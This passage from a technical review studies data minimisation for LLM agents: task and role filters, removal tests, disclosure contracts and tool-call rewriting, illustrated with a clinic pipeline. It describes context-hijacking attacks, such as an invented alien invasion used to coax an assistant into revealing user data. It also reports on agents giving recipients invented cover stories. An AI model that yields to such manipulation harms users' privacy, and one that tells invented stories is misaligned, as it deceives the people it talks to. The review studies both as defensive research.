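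The exact rates deserve some caution because they come from a rival's adaptation of the method, tested against the rival's own system. The explanation is still plausible, because a tutor's role matches "the pupil's question" as a whole, and the matching rule doesn't require the filter to split the question into parts.

Guo and Li's alternative masks anything that might identify the pupil, and separately extracts the numbers and relations in the problem so the tutor can still work. It stopped every attack, but their score for whether the problem could still be solved was 0.4151, compared with 0.7057 with no filter. Their abstract reports an "Exact Match" of 0.8267 when the system runs on GPT-4o, but in their results table that number is the share of key quantities recovered, and the exact match score is 0.0900.

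### Filtering by task

AirGapAgent, from 2024, predates Shi and colleagues' system and selects data according to the task. It was designed for a single personal assistant that deals with outsiders, for example to book a restaurant table. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's request and the user's data and selects what the request requires, guided by a general instruction about how freely to share. In symbols, *U*min = *M*(*t*, *U*), where *M* is the minimiser, *t* is the task and *U* is all the user's data. A second model talks to the restaurant and has only the selected data.

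The minimiser never sees what the outsider writes. Bagdasarian and colleagues wanted to stop an attack they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation that would justify disclosure. In one example, the restaurant announces that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals everything. Under such attacks, an ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra protected 45.2% of the data it should have withheld, down from 94.4% without an attack. With the minimiser, the figure was 96.7%, down from 97.2%. However, the assistant with the minimiser also shared less of the data it should have shared, 88.7% without an attack compared with 98.9% for the ordinary assistant.

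Role matching gives up part of this protection because Shi and colleagues' filter takes descriptions from the agents whose access it limits, whereas AirGapAgent's filter takes its instructions from the user. But a filter given only the overall task selects one set of data for every agent, so in a pipeline the diagnosis agent would receive everything that any of the three agents needed.

The AirGapAgent experiments also show how much the wording of a task or role description matters. Bagdasarian and colleagues ran the filter with a full description, such as answering a pharmacist's questions when booking a flu vaccine, and again with only the general area, such as health.

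| Task | Privacy with full description | Privacy with general area only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book a flu vaccine | 99.7% | 56.7% |
| Visit a social worker | 98.5% | 56.5% |
| Get film ideas | 95.7% | 50.0% |
| Book a restaurant table | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Arrange a job interview | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 96.8% | 68.6% |

"Health" covers both a vaccine booking and a full medical consultation, and a filter that can't distinguish them sends data suited to the consultation. The treatment agent's "patient-specific data" is similarly vague. In areas that imply little sharing, such as scheduling, the missing detail made almost no difference.

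Precise wording does not guarantee compliance either. *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes experiments in which an agent's role text expressly prohibited queries that reveal a particular person's rank, such as who is the oldest or lowest-scoring student. The agent still allowed queries for that student's ID.

The problem persists in newer models. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that even frontier models struggle to predict the least data a user can disclose and still get a useful answer. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (October 2026) still lists inferring a task's data needs from an ordinary-language description as an open challenge.

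### When the filter makes a mistake

A filter can err by letting through data it should have stopped or by stopping data that an agent needs. The effect of either error depends on whether a later agent can detect it. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors through a pipeline that summarises meetings. In its scenarios, the participants discuss ordinary business and a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party. The colleague joins later, and the summary goes to everyone.

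The pipeline has three agents. An extractor lists the events in the transcript, a checker separates private events from public ones, and a writer produces the summary. The checker either removes the private events or leaves them in with a mark. The writer either has the original transcript as well or has to rely on the checker. For GPT-4o, the error rates were as follows:

| Arrangement | Secret leaked | Public detail omitted | Either error |
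| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| One agent, told to work in steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Checker marks, writer has transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Checker removes, writer has transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Checker marks, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Checker removes, no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 23.0% |

In the paper's main result, leaks fell 18 points, from 23.0% to 5.0%. Omissions rose by 8 points in the same arrangement, so the share of summaries with either error hardly improved. A single agent told to work in steps leaked even less than the best pipeline but omitted far more, so the pipeline's advantage is a better balance between the two errors.

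The last arrangement is the closest to Shi and colleagues' design, because the writer sees only what the checker forwards. It leaked the secret in 15.0% of cases, nearly twice as often as when the checker left private events in and marked them. A likely reason is that when the checker fails to remove a secret, the writer receives it without any warning and treats it as public. With marking, the writer at least has a sign that some of the material is sensitive.

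This depends on the writer. With Llama 3.1 70B as the writer and the transcript available, marking private data led to leaks in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.0% when the data was removed. Marking also passes the private data to the next agent, which a filter is supposed to prevent.

Li and colleagues also looked at where errors began, using six models and a checker that removed private events. Between 67% and 95% of omissions started with the extractor. On average, the checker restored 64% of the public details that the pipeline recovered and made 72% of the successful removals of private ones. The writer caught much of the remainder, and final leak rates ranged from 3% to 24%. A weaker checker left much more private content. In tests where the writer had no transcript, private content remained after the checker's turn in 33.0% of cases with GPT-4o and 79.5% with Llama 3.1 70B, which is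 consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding about weak filters.

The checker could repair omissions because it had the transcript. In Shi and colleagues' system, the working agents have nothing to compare the filtered data with. If the filter fails to send Marsh's allergies, the medication agent receives a record without an allergy field, which looks the same as the record of a patient who has none. Taking the transcript away from the writer raised omissions from 20.0% to 47.0% in Li and colleagues' two-agent version on Llama 3.1 70B, where the first agent forwarded only public events. A safer filter would indicate that a field exists and has been withheld, so that the agent can request it.

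### Roles as an upper limit

Later work mostly derives permissions from sources other than the agent's role description. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research from 2024 to 2026, describes methods that use the text of a task, the agent's plan, an organisation's rules or the user's preferences. Where roles are still used, they tend to set an upper limit on access. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that the role fix the most an agent may ever access and that each task narrow this further.

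Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured what each of three layers contributes to limiting an agent's permissions. The test used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, each labelled with the minimum it needed of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. The first layer allows whatever the agent's department may use. In the second, a small language model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent gets only the permissions that both layers allow. The third layer, which bans certain combinations of permissions, added no measurable benefit when the other two were working.

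Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared exposure with that of an agent holding all 15 permissions. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and role limits combined with the task model removed 84.4%. The roles in this test were whole departments, so a narrower role such as "medication agent" would presumably remove more by itself.

The 84.4% includes permissions the system took away by mistake. In 21% of tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed, which is above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use. Permission to read databases, the one most likely to expose user records, made up a quarter of the permissions granted unnecessarily.

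The task model has 355 million parameters, is about as accurate on this job as the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, and can run on a company's own machines. It reads the task description but not the data. At least for this kind of decision, the filter doesn't need the complete view of the user that Shi and colleagues gave theirs.

*CAPMAS* (2026) also starts from the user's request and is built for many agents that delegate work to each other. A model translates the request into a limited set of privileges, which are passed along with the work as tokens. An agent can pass on a token with fewer privileges, but Zhou and Zhang explain that the cryptography prevents it from adding any. A mistake in the original grant therefore can't grow as agents delegate the work, but if the model grants too many privileges at the start, the first agent holds a valid token for all of them.

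*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) reverses the procedure and derives roles from data. The designers list the processes the system must perform and the data each one touches. A role is a group of processes, and it can access all the data those processes touch. If a role would reach data its processes don't need, the designers split it into smaller roles.

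For the clinic's medication agent, the list might have two processes: choosing a drug, which needs the test results and allergies, and setting a dose, which needs age and kidney function. The list determines which data the agent can access, and an auditor can check each item against the process that requires it. Someone has to write the list first, which is easier for a pipeline with fixed roles than for an assistant that works out its steps as it goes.

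## Testing whether an agent needs a piece of data

We can test whether an agent needs a field by removing it and checking whether the agent can still do its work correctly. This is more direct than relying on a list that ties each field to a process, because the list is someone's opinion about what the process needs. A role description is even weaker evidence than the list.

### The removal test

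Zhang and colleagues used this idea to set the limits for their benchmark of agents that take too much data. For each task, they wrote down the output or action that would complete it, then recorded the source, fields, time period and file format it involved. They then asked whether the task could still be completed correctly without each item. If it could, the item was out of scope, even if it was useful as confirmation or background. A task could have several equally valid minimal sets.

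In one case, a user asks for a scholarship report in Word format. The report contains the grades, research record, financial need and recommendation that a committee has to review. A spreadsheet with the same name adds details of psychiatric treatment and an old complaint about a dormitory. The committee can do its job without the spreadsheet, so those details are out of scope.

In this protocol, people reason about what a task needs instead of running an agent with each item deleted. *GapLeak* (2026), which tests agents that fill in web forms, identifies the necessary fields from the form and the task's known solution, and treats every optional field as unnecessary. This is quick, but it lets the form's designer decide what is necessary. If a clinic's form requires a home address, the address counts as necessary even if nobody uses it.

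An actual deletion can mislead in the same way. *DetourBench* (2026) reports deleting 314 steps, one at a time, from the best routes through 25 tasks. In 309 cases the agent could no longer reach its target, and in the other five a substitute was available. But the tasks had built-in prerequisites, so the deletions showed only that the route required a step, not that the step's content affected the decision. For four tasks, the benchmark therefore also checks this by changing a key fact and recalculating the decision.

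The clinic could use both checks. If its software rejects any prescription without an insurance number, deleting the number stops the job. Swapping in a different valid number wouldn't change the drug or dose, so the agent that chooses them could work with a placeholder.

### Eight fields and 256 subsets

Suppose the medication agent has to choose Joan Marsh's drug and dose and write a prescription that the pharmacy can match to her. The pharmacy accepts either her insurance number or her name with her date of birth. The diagnosis agent has already identified the infection. Removing one field at a time might give these results:

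| Field removed | Task still completed correctly? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Yes | The insurance number identifies her |
| Date of birth | No | The dose depends on age |
| Home address | Yes | Nothing depends on it |
| Insurance number | Yes | Name and date of birth identify her |
| Symptoms | Yes | The diagnosis is already known |
| Medical history | No | The dose depends on kidney disease |
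| Test results | No | The drug depends on the bacteria |
| Allergies | No | The agent may prescribe penicillin |

If extra data never makes the agent perform worse, any field whose removal caused one of the four failures must be in every set of fields that lets the agent complete the task.

The four passes are less conclusive. Name and insurance number both look unnecessary because each can replace the other. A designer who removed all four fields would produce a prescription that doesn't identify the patient.

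A complete test would try all 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the eight fields. Twelve of these work. Each contains the four essential fields and at least one identifier, while the address and symptoms are optional. Only two of the twelve are minimal, and they consist of the essential four plus either the name or the insurance number.

A tester can find one minimal set with fewer tests by removing one field at a time and leaving it out of later tests if the task still works. Eight tests are enough, but the order determines which minimal set the tester finds. For example, trying the insurance number before the name removes the number and keeps the name. It therefore makes sense to start with the fields that would do the most harm if they leaked.

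*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) demonstrated the problem with substitutes in small models trained to look up stored records. When only one record held the answer, hiding it changed the answer in 98% of examples. When there were several copies, hiding any one made no difference. Testing which records were sufficient on their own worked much better. It recovered exactly the right group of interchangeable records in 70% to 82% of examples, and the group it found included a sufficient record in over 99%.

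In the same experiments, hiding irrelevant records raised accuracy on simple lookups from 93% to as much as 99%. So extra data can make a model perform worse, and the shortcut of eight tests may occasionally miss a smaller set that works.

### How many runs are enough

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so each removal should be tested several times. Suppose the medication agent writes a correct prescription in 20 out of 20 runs without seeing the patient's symptoms. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 13.9%. At 95% confidence, the agent could still fail up to about 14% of the time.

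Getting the upper limit down to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Testing the removal of each of the eight fields on its own would therefore take 2,392 runs, and testing all 256 subsets would take 76,544. A test on invented patients can be run that many times, but few clinics would do it for every role. The test also needs runs with the full record, since some of the agent's failures may be unrelated to the missing field.

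Even if an agent answers correctly without a piece of data, it may still need that data. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an American travel guide with the sentence about driving on the right deleted. A model asked which side to drive on may still answer correctly, because it assumes the right by default. Lei and Liu compared deleting a sentence that supported the answer with deleting an equally long sentence that did not. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the answer.

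The medication agent could also pass the allergy test by luck. If it usually prescribes something other than penicillin for urinary infections, removing the allergy data won't change its prescriptions until it gets a case where penicillin is its first choice.

A different model may also have different defaults. When a deletion left one model's answer unchanged, Lei and Liu tested models from other families. In six of ten pairings, deleting the supporting sentence changed the other model's answer more often than deleting the irrelevant one did. The result of a removal test therefore applies only to the model tested, and a clinic that changes models should repeat the test.

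Their detector uses the scores that the model gives every possible next word, not just the answer. Among pairs with unchanged answers, it identified the deletion of real evidence 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the best existing method. A clinic that rents a model may not have access to those scores.

### Fields that matter only for some patients

Repeating a test on one patient gives little information about other patients. If a field matters for one patient in 50, a test on 20 randomly chosen patients has a 67% chance of including none for whom it matters, so the field would look unnecessary in most such tests.

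Varying the hidden value works better than waiting for the right patient to turn up. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, worked this out for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Let *R* be the fields a person reveals, with values *x*ᵣ, and let *X*ᵤ stand for the unknown values of the rest. *R* is a "core feature set" if, for some answer *y*,

Pr( *f*(*x*ᵣ, *X*ᵤ) = *y* ) ≥ 1 − δ

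where *f* is the classifier and δ is the failure probability that the designer will accept. With δ = 0, the answer must be the same whatever the hidden values turn out to be.

Their example is a loan decision with three inputs, each between −1 and 1. The classifier approves the loan if

job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income ≥ 0

The lender already knows the applicant's job. Applicant A has a job score of 1. Location and income can lower the total by at most 1, so approval is certain and A need not reveal either. Applicant B has a job score of −0.9, so the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. Once B reveals a location score of 1, the highest possible total is −0.9, so refusal is certain and B's income can stay private.

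The two applicants need to reveal different fields for the same decision, so the algorithm requests one field at a time. It chooses the field expected to reduce uncertainty most and stops once the decision is settled. On standard datasets, people could reveal as little as 10% of their sensitive data without making the decisions less accurate.

A clinic could apply the same reasoning to allergies by filling the allergy field with different allergies and checking whether the correct prescription changes. It changes for some allergies, so the agent has to see the field even for a patient who has none, unless something else in the record has already ruled out every drug that an allergy could affect. Deleting the field for patients with no allergies would wrongly suggest that the agent can do without it.

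For simple classifiers, a formula can determine whether the hidden values could change the output. No such formula exists for a language model, so the tester has to choose plausible values and run the agent on each.

An agent needs some fields only for an occasional version of its job, such as the home address in Shi and colleagues' example of a medicine delivery. It seems better to treat delivery as a separate task with its own set of allowed fields than to send every patient's address in case someone wants a delivery.

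### Less precise values

An agent may need some of the information in a field but not its exact value. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer centre, although the city would have been enough.

Marsh's date of birth is similar, but how precise it needs to be depends on the decision. If the dosing rule changes at 65, "65 or over" is as good as 4 March 1961, while "60 to 69" is useless because it spans the threshold. If each of the eight fields can be exact, coarser or absent, the number of combinations rises from 256 to 3⁸ = 6,561.

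*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* describes a way to search such combinations without trying them all. The researchers first tested each personal detail in a prompt separately, both by deleting it and by making it less specific. If both changes spoiled the answer, they kept the detail intact. They then started from the most heavily edited version of the prompt and restored details step by step, trying the more private versions first, until the answer was good enough.

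On real chatbot prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed only 5.7% intact. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% intact. A stronger model can apparently fill in more gaps, so a set of allowed data based on tests with a weak model may include more than a strong one needs.

On medical and legal exam questions, GPT-4.1 needed only 1.0% of the details intact. That figure deserves more caution because a version of a question passed if the model answered it correctly five times out of five, and five correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers also warn that models may have seen the questions in training and could therefore remember the answer without the patient's details.

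Models that had to predict their own needs tended to make a detail less precise when they could have left it out.

### Tasks without a correct answer

The removal test requires a way to tell whether the agent did the task correctly. A prescription can be checked, but "help Joan Marsh look after her health this year" has no single correct result, and nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant.

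For open-ended prompts, the same researchers had GPT-4o compare the answer to the edited prompt with the answer to the original. Data then counts as necessary only if GPT-4o rates the answer worse without it, which is a much softer standard. The comparison could also miss a serious omission if neither answer contains the advice Marsh needs.

Another option is to divide the open-ended task into smaller ones. An agent that books a kidney check-up needs less data than one that plans a year of care, and the result of the booking can be tested. The agent can start with little data and request more as each step requires it, much as Tran and Fioretto's algorithm does. But a language model then decides what to request, and models are bad at identifying which data they need. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending ambiguous items to a person for review.

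### What the recipient needs to know

*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers what the recipient of a message needs. It defines "information sufficiency" as the task of writing a reply that achieves its purpose while revealing as little private information as possible. For example, a manager who receives a request for time off needs enough information to decide whether to approve it and to arrange cover, but doesn't need to know that the employee is going to a job interview.

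They compared three ways to write such a reply. The agent could leave out the private fact, replace it with something vaguer but true, or give a plausible cover story, such as a training course. They call the last option pseudonymisation.

The experiment used 792 scenarios and seven models. The recipients ranged from institutions to friends and partners, and the private facts from embarrassing ones to ones that could lead to discrimination. After the agent's first reply, a model playing the recipient asked two natural follow-up questions. Another model then read the conversation and tried to guess the private facts. An exact guess scored 1 and a guess in the right category scored 0.5. These are the averages across the seven models:

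| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
| Leave it out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Make it vaguer | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Cover story | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

The combined score is usefulness multiplied by one minus leakage. Xiao and colleagues conclude that cover stories offer the best balance, and that vague replies do badly because they sound evasive and invite more questions.

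I would put more weight on the leakage column.

Leaving the fact out leaked the least in all seven models, even after the follow-up questions. Cover stories had the highest combined score because the judging model rated them more useful, but its usefulness rating depended partly on whether the recipient was satisfied, and a false answer can satisfy a recipient. The choice of strategy explained only 1.0% of the variation in combined scores, while differences between scenarios explained 98.4%. For instance, a request for a flexible schedule during chemotherapy reveals the illness however the agent words it.

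Xiao and colleagues allow cover stories only for facts about the user, and not when the recipient legitimately needs the exact value, as in medical treatment. One of their examples breaks the first restriction, because the agent attributes a colleague's misconduct to an invented employee.

An invented kidney function would be dangerous in the clinic, but it is still useful there to consider what the recipient needs. The medication agent may need only "reduced kidney function, no penicillins", not the history behind it. The poor result for vague replies may not carry over either, because the agent that answered the follow-up questions in the experiment had the private fact throughout. An agent that receives only "65 or over" from a filter has no exact date of birth to reveal.

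### The case for giving agents more context

The strongest practical objection to this testing is that agents do better work when they know more. A doctor with the whole record may notice a connection nobody thought to list. If Marsh still takes an antidepressant, for example, it could interact with some antibiotics, even though her treatment for depression looks irrelevant to her infection. The removal test as Zhang and colleagues apply it would also exclude data that only confirms a conclusion, though in medicine confirmation can catch a mistake.

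These benefits can be measured separately for each field. In the antidepressant example, the useful field is her current medication, which the agent can have without an account of her mental health in 2015.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement on simulated household and science tasks in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. Agents normally carry forward everything they have seen and done. The researchers searched for small programs that keep only what the agent needs for the next step, and compared the results on 254 new tasks, with three runs of each.

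Agents with the reduced information read up to 71% less text than agents with the full history and succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.2%. Agents that received only the most recent part of the history, cut to about the same length as the reduced information, succeeded 71.9% of the time, which suggests that the choice of information mattered more than the amount.

Chittepu and colleagues then hid one type of information at a time from the agent:

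| Information hidden | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Progress through the task | −36.1 points |
| Recent observations | −29.3 points |
| Places already searched | −29.1 points |
| Knowledge of objects and containers | −15.5 points |
| Result of the last action | −10.0 points |
| Items carried | −8.5 points |
| Current location | −5.2 points |
| Goal | +0.5 points, no clear effect |

Removing the goal made no difference because the agent's instructions already stated it, so this is another case where the agent's need for a piece of data was hidden because it had a substitute. The results also show why a log of what an agent mentions is a poor guide to what it uses. In one group of tasks, the agent never mentioned the markers that recorded which objects were clean. But without them, its success rate fell from 73% to 4%, because it kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of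 steps.

None of this information was personal, and an average success rate can hide a rare but serious failure. The comparison with the full history is also consistent with a true drop in success rate of up to 1.8 percentage points. That hardly matters when an agent is tidying a simulated kitchen, but in a clinic it would mean up to 18 more failures per thousand prescriptions.

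## Limiting what agents send to tools and to each other

A removal test shows which data an agent needs to read, but it doesn't limit what the agent then sends to tools or other agents. The clinic's medication agent needs data about Joan Marsh's kidney disease, but the agent that books her follow-up appointment and a tool that checks a pharmacy's stock don't.

### Choosing the least revealing message

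Xu and colleagues address this with Minimum-Necessary Communication, a protocol published in August 2026. It replaces an agent's free choice of words with a selection in five steps:

1. The application issues a disclosure contract, a machine-checked record of what an agent may release and on what terms.
2. When an agent has something to send, the application generates a list of candidate messages, which may range from a full explanation to a bare result.
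3. A validator discards every candidate that breaks the contract or leaves the recipient unable to do its part of the job.
4. The system selects the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk of revealing the private facts.
5. A reference monitor, a program outside the model that all messages, tool calls, log entries and memory accesses must pass through, attaches the contract to the message and enforces it from then on.

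The contract has six terms, written *c* = (*p*, *r*, *F*, *ℓ*, *φ*, *μ*). The right-hand column shows the paper's example, in which an agent tells a coordinator when its user can attend a meeting.

| Term | Meaning | Scheduling example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | Purpose | Schedule a meeting |
| *r* | Recipient | The coordinator |
| *F* | Fields | Whether a slot is feasible; the selected slot |
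| *ℓ* | Lifetime | One turn |
| *φ* | Onward routes, such as other agents and logs | No forwarding |
| *μ* | Whether an agent may write it to memory | No |

The selection in steps 3 and 4 has this form:

*d*\* = arg min *R*(*d*; *H*, *Z*) over all *d* in *D*, subject to valid(*d*) = 1 and need(*d*, *p*, *r*) = 1

*D* is the list of candidates, *H* the messages sent so far, *Z* the public information and *R* the estimated risk. The two conditions are the validator's checks, and "arg min" means the candidate with the smallest *R*.

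Agents often build new messages from ones they have received. A derived item inherits the contract of its source and can only keep or narrow its scope:

*F*′ ⊆ *F*, *φ*′ ⊆ *φ*, *ℓ*′ ≤ *ℓ*, *μ*′ ≤ *μ*

If a message expires after one turn, for example, a summary of it can't last a week. CAPMAS applies a similar rule to permissions.

### The scheduling example

Suppose the user has dialysis every Tuesday and Thursday morning, and the coordinator asks the user's agent for a possible time. The candidates might look like this, with invented wording and risk scores:

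| Candidate message | Within the contract? | Enough to book the meeting? | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Busy Tuesday and Thursday mornings for dialysis; otherwise free" | No | Yes | 0.95 |
| "Busy Tuesday and Thursday mornings; otherwise free" | No | Yes | 0.40 |
| "Wednesday at 2 pm works" | Yes | Yes | 0.05 |
| "A time can be found" | Yes | No | 0.01 |

The system sends the third message. The fourth reveals less, but the coordinator can't book anything with it. The second omits the reason but still hints at it.

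If the coordinator had proposed Wednesday at 2 pm, a plain "yes" would have been enough, so the minimum depends on the question. It also depends on the list of candidates, because without the third candidate the system would have had nothing to send. Xu and colleagues define "minimum-necessary" only relative to the candidates that the application's developers provide, and don't claim to find the least revealing message possible.

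### What selection and contracts each contribute

The main experiment used MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents coordinate while each has private constraints. Xu and colleagues ran 200 scenarios on each of three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), giving 600 paired runs per policy. They used five attack programs to test whether the private fact could be guessed, first from the public result alone and then after adding the internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory. The excess inference is the difference in accuracy between the two tests, and the table gives it for the most successful attacker.

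In a separate test, the text of a message stayed the same during attempts to forward, log or store it, or to retrieve it after it had expired, all against the rules. The last column shows how often these attempts succeeded.

| Policy | Task success | Excess inference | Scope violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 97.6% |
| Rewrite the text only | 32.5% | 6.3 points | 99.9% |
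| Send only a short receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 points | 95.4% |
| Reference monitor only | 40.2% | 24.6 points | 0.8% |
| Selection with a contract | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 0.4% |
| The same, with a cumulative budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4% |
| The same, with a budget and delegation | 37.8% | 1.7 points | 0.3% |

Contracts cut scope violations to 0.4%, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary reference monitor. The paper emphasises the fall from 99.9% with rewriting alone, but the monitor is a fairer comparison because rewriting a message does nothing to stop the recipient from forwarding it. Sending only a short receipt, which states the result without the reasons, limits excess inference just as well as the full protocol does. The protocol's advantage is that it limits both inference and reuse, while the receipt limits only inference and the monitor only reuse.

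Agents with a contract also completed 19 percentage points more tasks than agents that shared everything. Irrelevant text may have distracted these models, which succeeded only 37.3% of the time when they had all the information. A stronger model would probably gain less from a contract. It is harder to explain why agents that used rewriting completed 24 points fewer tasks than agents with a contract, since Xu and colleagues included rewriting to control for the benefit of sending the same short receipt.

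In a smaller test with 50 scenarios from AgentLeak, no internal leaks were detected when the model wrote its own message under the contract, but only 64% of the tasks succeeded because the model made formatting and copying errors. When ordinary software assembled the message from the permitted fields, all 50 succeeded. A clinic's handovers are regular enough for software to do this, but an assistant that gets a new kind of request every day would need a person or another model to keep writing candidates.

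### A budget for repeated messages

A coordinator could ask about one slot after another until the permitted answers reveal the whole pattern of the user's week. To prevent this, the version with a cumulative budget charges each message for the risk it adds:

charge(*d*) = max{0, *r*(*H* ⊕ *d*, *Z*) − *r*(*H*, *Z*)}

Here *r* is the estimated risk from everything sent so far, and *H* ⊕ *d* is the history with the new message added. The total of all charges must not exceed a budget *B*, and each message also has its own limit. Suppose *B* is 0.5 and three answers would raise the estimated risk from 0 to 0.20, then 0.35, then 0.60. The system sends the first two and refuses the third.

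| Budget | Task success | Excess inference | Runs in which the system abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Xu and colleagues choose a budget of 0.5 as the balanced setting. But the contract version without a budget had the same excess inference, 3.5 points, and completed 56.7% of tasks. On this benchmark, the recommended budget therefore lowered task success by about two points without improving privacy. A budget of 0.2 reduced excess inference by 1.4 points but lowered task success by 7.5 points. Budgets may be more useful over a long series of meetings, and Xu and colleagues report that taking history into account reduced accumulated leakage in separate tests of repeated scheduling.

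Studies disagree about how much leakage builds up over time. In 970 runs of up to 20 turns, Ogundoyin and Ikram counted 311 first disclosures in what the agents wrote, 188 of them between the first and third turns. They found no evidence of sustained accumulation, although 69 first disclosures came in the last ten turns. *AgentCIScope* also reports only a weak effect of run length, with average leakage changing by less than 5% between the shortest and longest runs for most combinations of framework and model. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that longer dialogues leaked up to three times as much.

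These studies mostly measure which facts agents disclose, whereas a budget is meant to catch hints that seem harmless individually but together reveal private information. *InferPriv* (2026) is a benchmark that tests what a curious but otherwise honest recipient can infer from an assistant's reply. Recipients inferred substantially more from indirect cues than the assistants disclosed directly, and telling the assistants to protect privacy reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

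Such hints are hard to quantify. Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for privacy over a whole session as an open problem, and rate the few defences against combined leakage as the least mature. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud model helps a small local model answer questions about private documents, but receives only the text of the answer. A ledger counts the information in each answer in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. A limit of 16 nats stopped the system from revealing a planted secret code, which it revealed in 46 of 48 attempts without a limit. But every answer to a set of maths problems exceeded 16 nats, so the same limit removed the benefit of using the cloud model. The counts are upper bounds, so much of what they included may not have been private information.

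### When no safe message exists

Sometimes the recipient needs the private fact itself, or something that reveals it. Xu and colleagues tested 400 cases in which a bare receipt was not always enough. Agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of the tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. With a contract, exposure fell to 4.2% and task success to 68.4%, largely because the system abstained in 22.8% of cases.

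Besides abstaining, the system can ask the user for approval or delegate the calculation to a trusted broker, which can read the private data but returns only a permitted result or a failure code. Agents with a budget and a broker completed 80.4% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 1.6%. They used the broker in 41.6% of cases.

At the clinic, a broker could read Marsh's age and kidney function and return a safe dose to a medication agent that another company runs. The broker then holds the sensitive data, as Shi and colleagues' filter does. Delegation can also disrupt a job that didn't need it. In the MAGPIE runs, the coordinator failed to adapt its plan to the result 293 times with a broker, compared with 102 times with the contract alone.

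### Rewriting the data that goes to tools

Tools run by outside companies are a separate problem because the model writes the arguments of each call itself instead of choosing from a list of candidates. Li and Xu tested three models on 20 everyday tasks. With ordinary instructions, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained personal data that the tool didn't need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks". Explicit privacy instructions lowered the share of calls with unneeded data to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B.

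ToolMinimize, a system published in August 2026, intercepts a call after the model has written it and before the tool receives it. It first looks for sensitive items in the arguments, including indirect ones such as the name of a cancer hospital. It then scores the loss of privacy the call would cause, works out from the tool's published description which data the tool needs, and rewrites the rest. It can delete a value, make it less precise, shorten it or replace it with an invented one.

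The privacy cost is the sum over all the items it detects:

*PC* = Σ *S* × *E* × *N*

*S* is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. *E* is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. *N* is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't.

In the weather example, the agent sends a cancer centre's name (sensitivity 4), street address (3) and postcode (3) to an outside company with no agreement, so the cost is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. With an agreement, *E* would be 0.8 and the cost would be 8. Sending only "New York, NY" reduces the cost to zero, because the weather service needs the city.

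On 307 live tool calls from three models, ToolMinimize reduced the cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, with a median delay of 1.77 milliseconds. The paper also reports 100% "task validity", which means only that the rewritten arguments had the right format and kept every field marked as necessary. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to completion, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests from which the software had deleted the address. On 50 scenarios written in the style of another benchmark, task validity fell to 60%.

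The reductions in the score also count only the items that the software detects. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding a name-recognition program raised this to 73.9%. Any item it misses goes to the tool unchanged and does not affect the score.

The basic version also misses unnecessary details in emails. Because an email tool needs a message body, it treats everything in the body as necessary and does not penalize mentioning the panic attacks. An optional step uses GPT-4o to judge whether each item matters to the task. This raised the reductions to between 85.1% and 95.6%, but added about 800 milliseconds per call and made the result depend on a language model's judgement again. Li and Xu tested only older models, although the approach does not depend on which model writes the call.

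### Other ways to control the same flows

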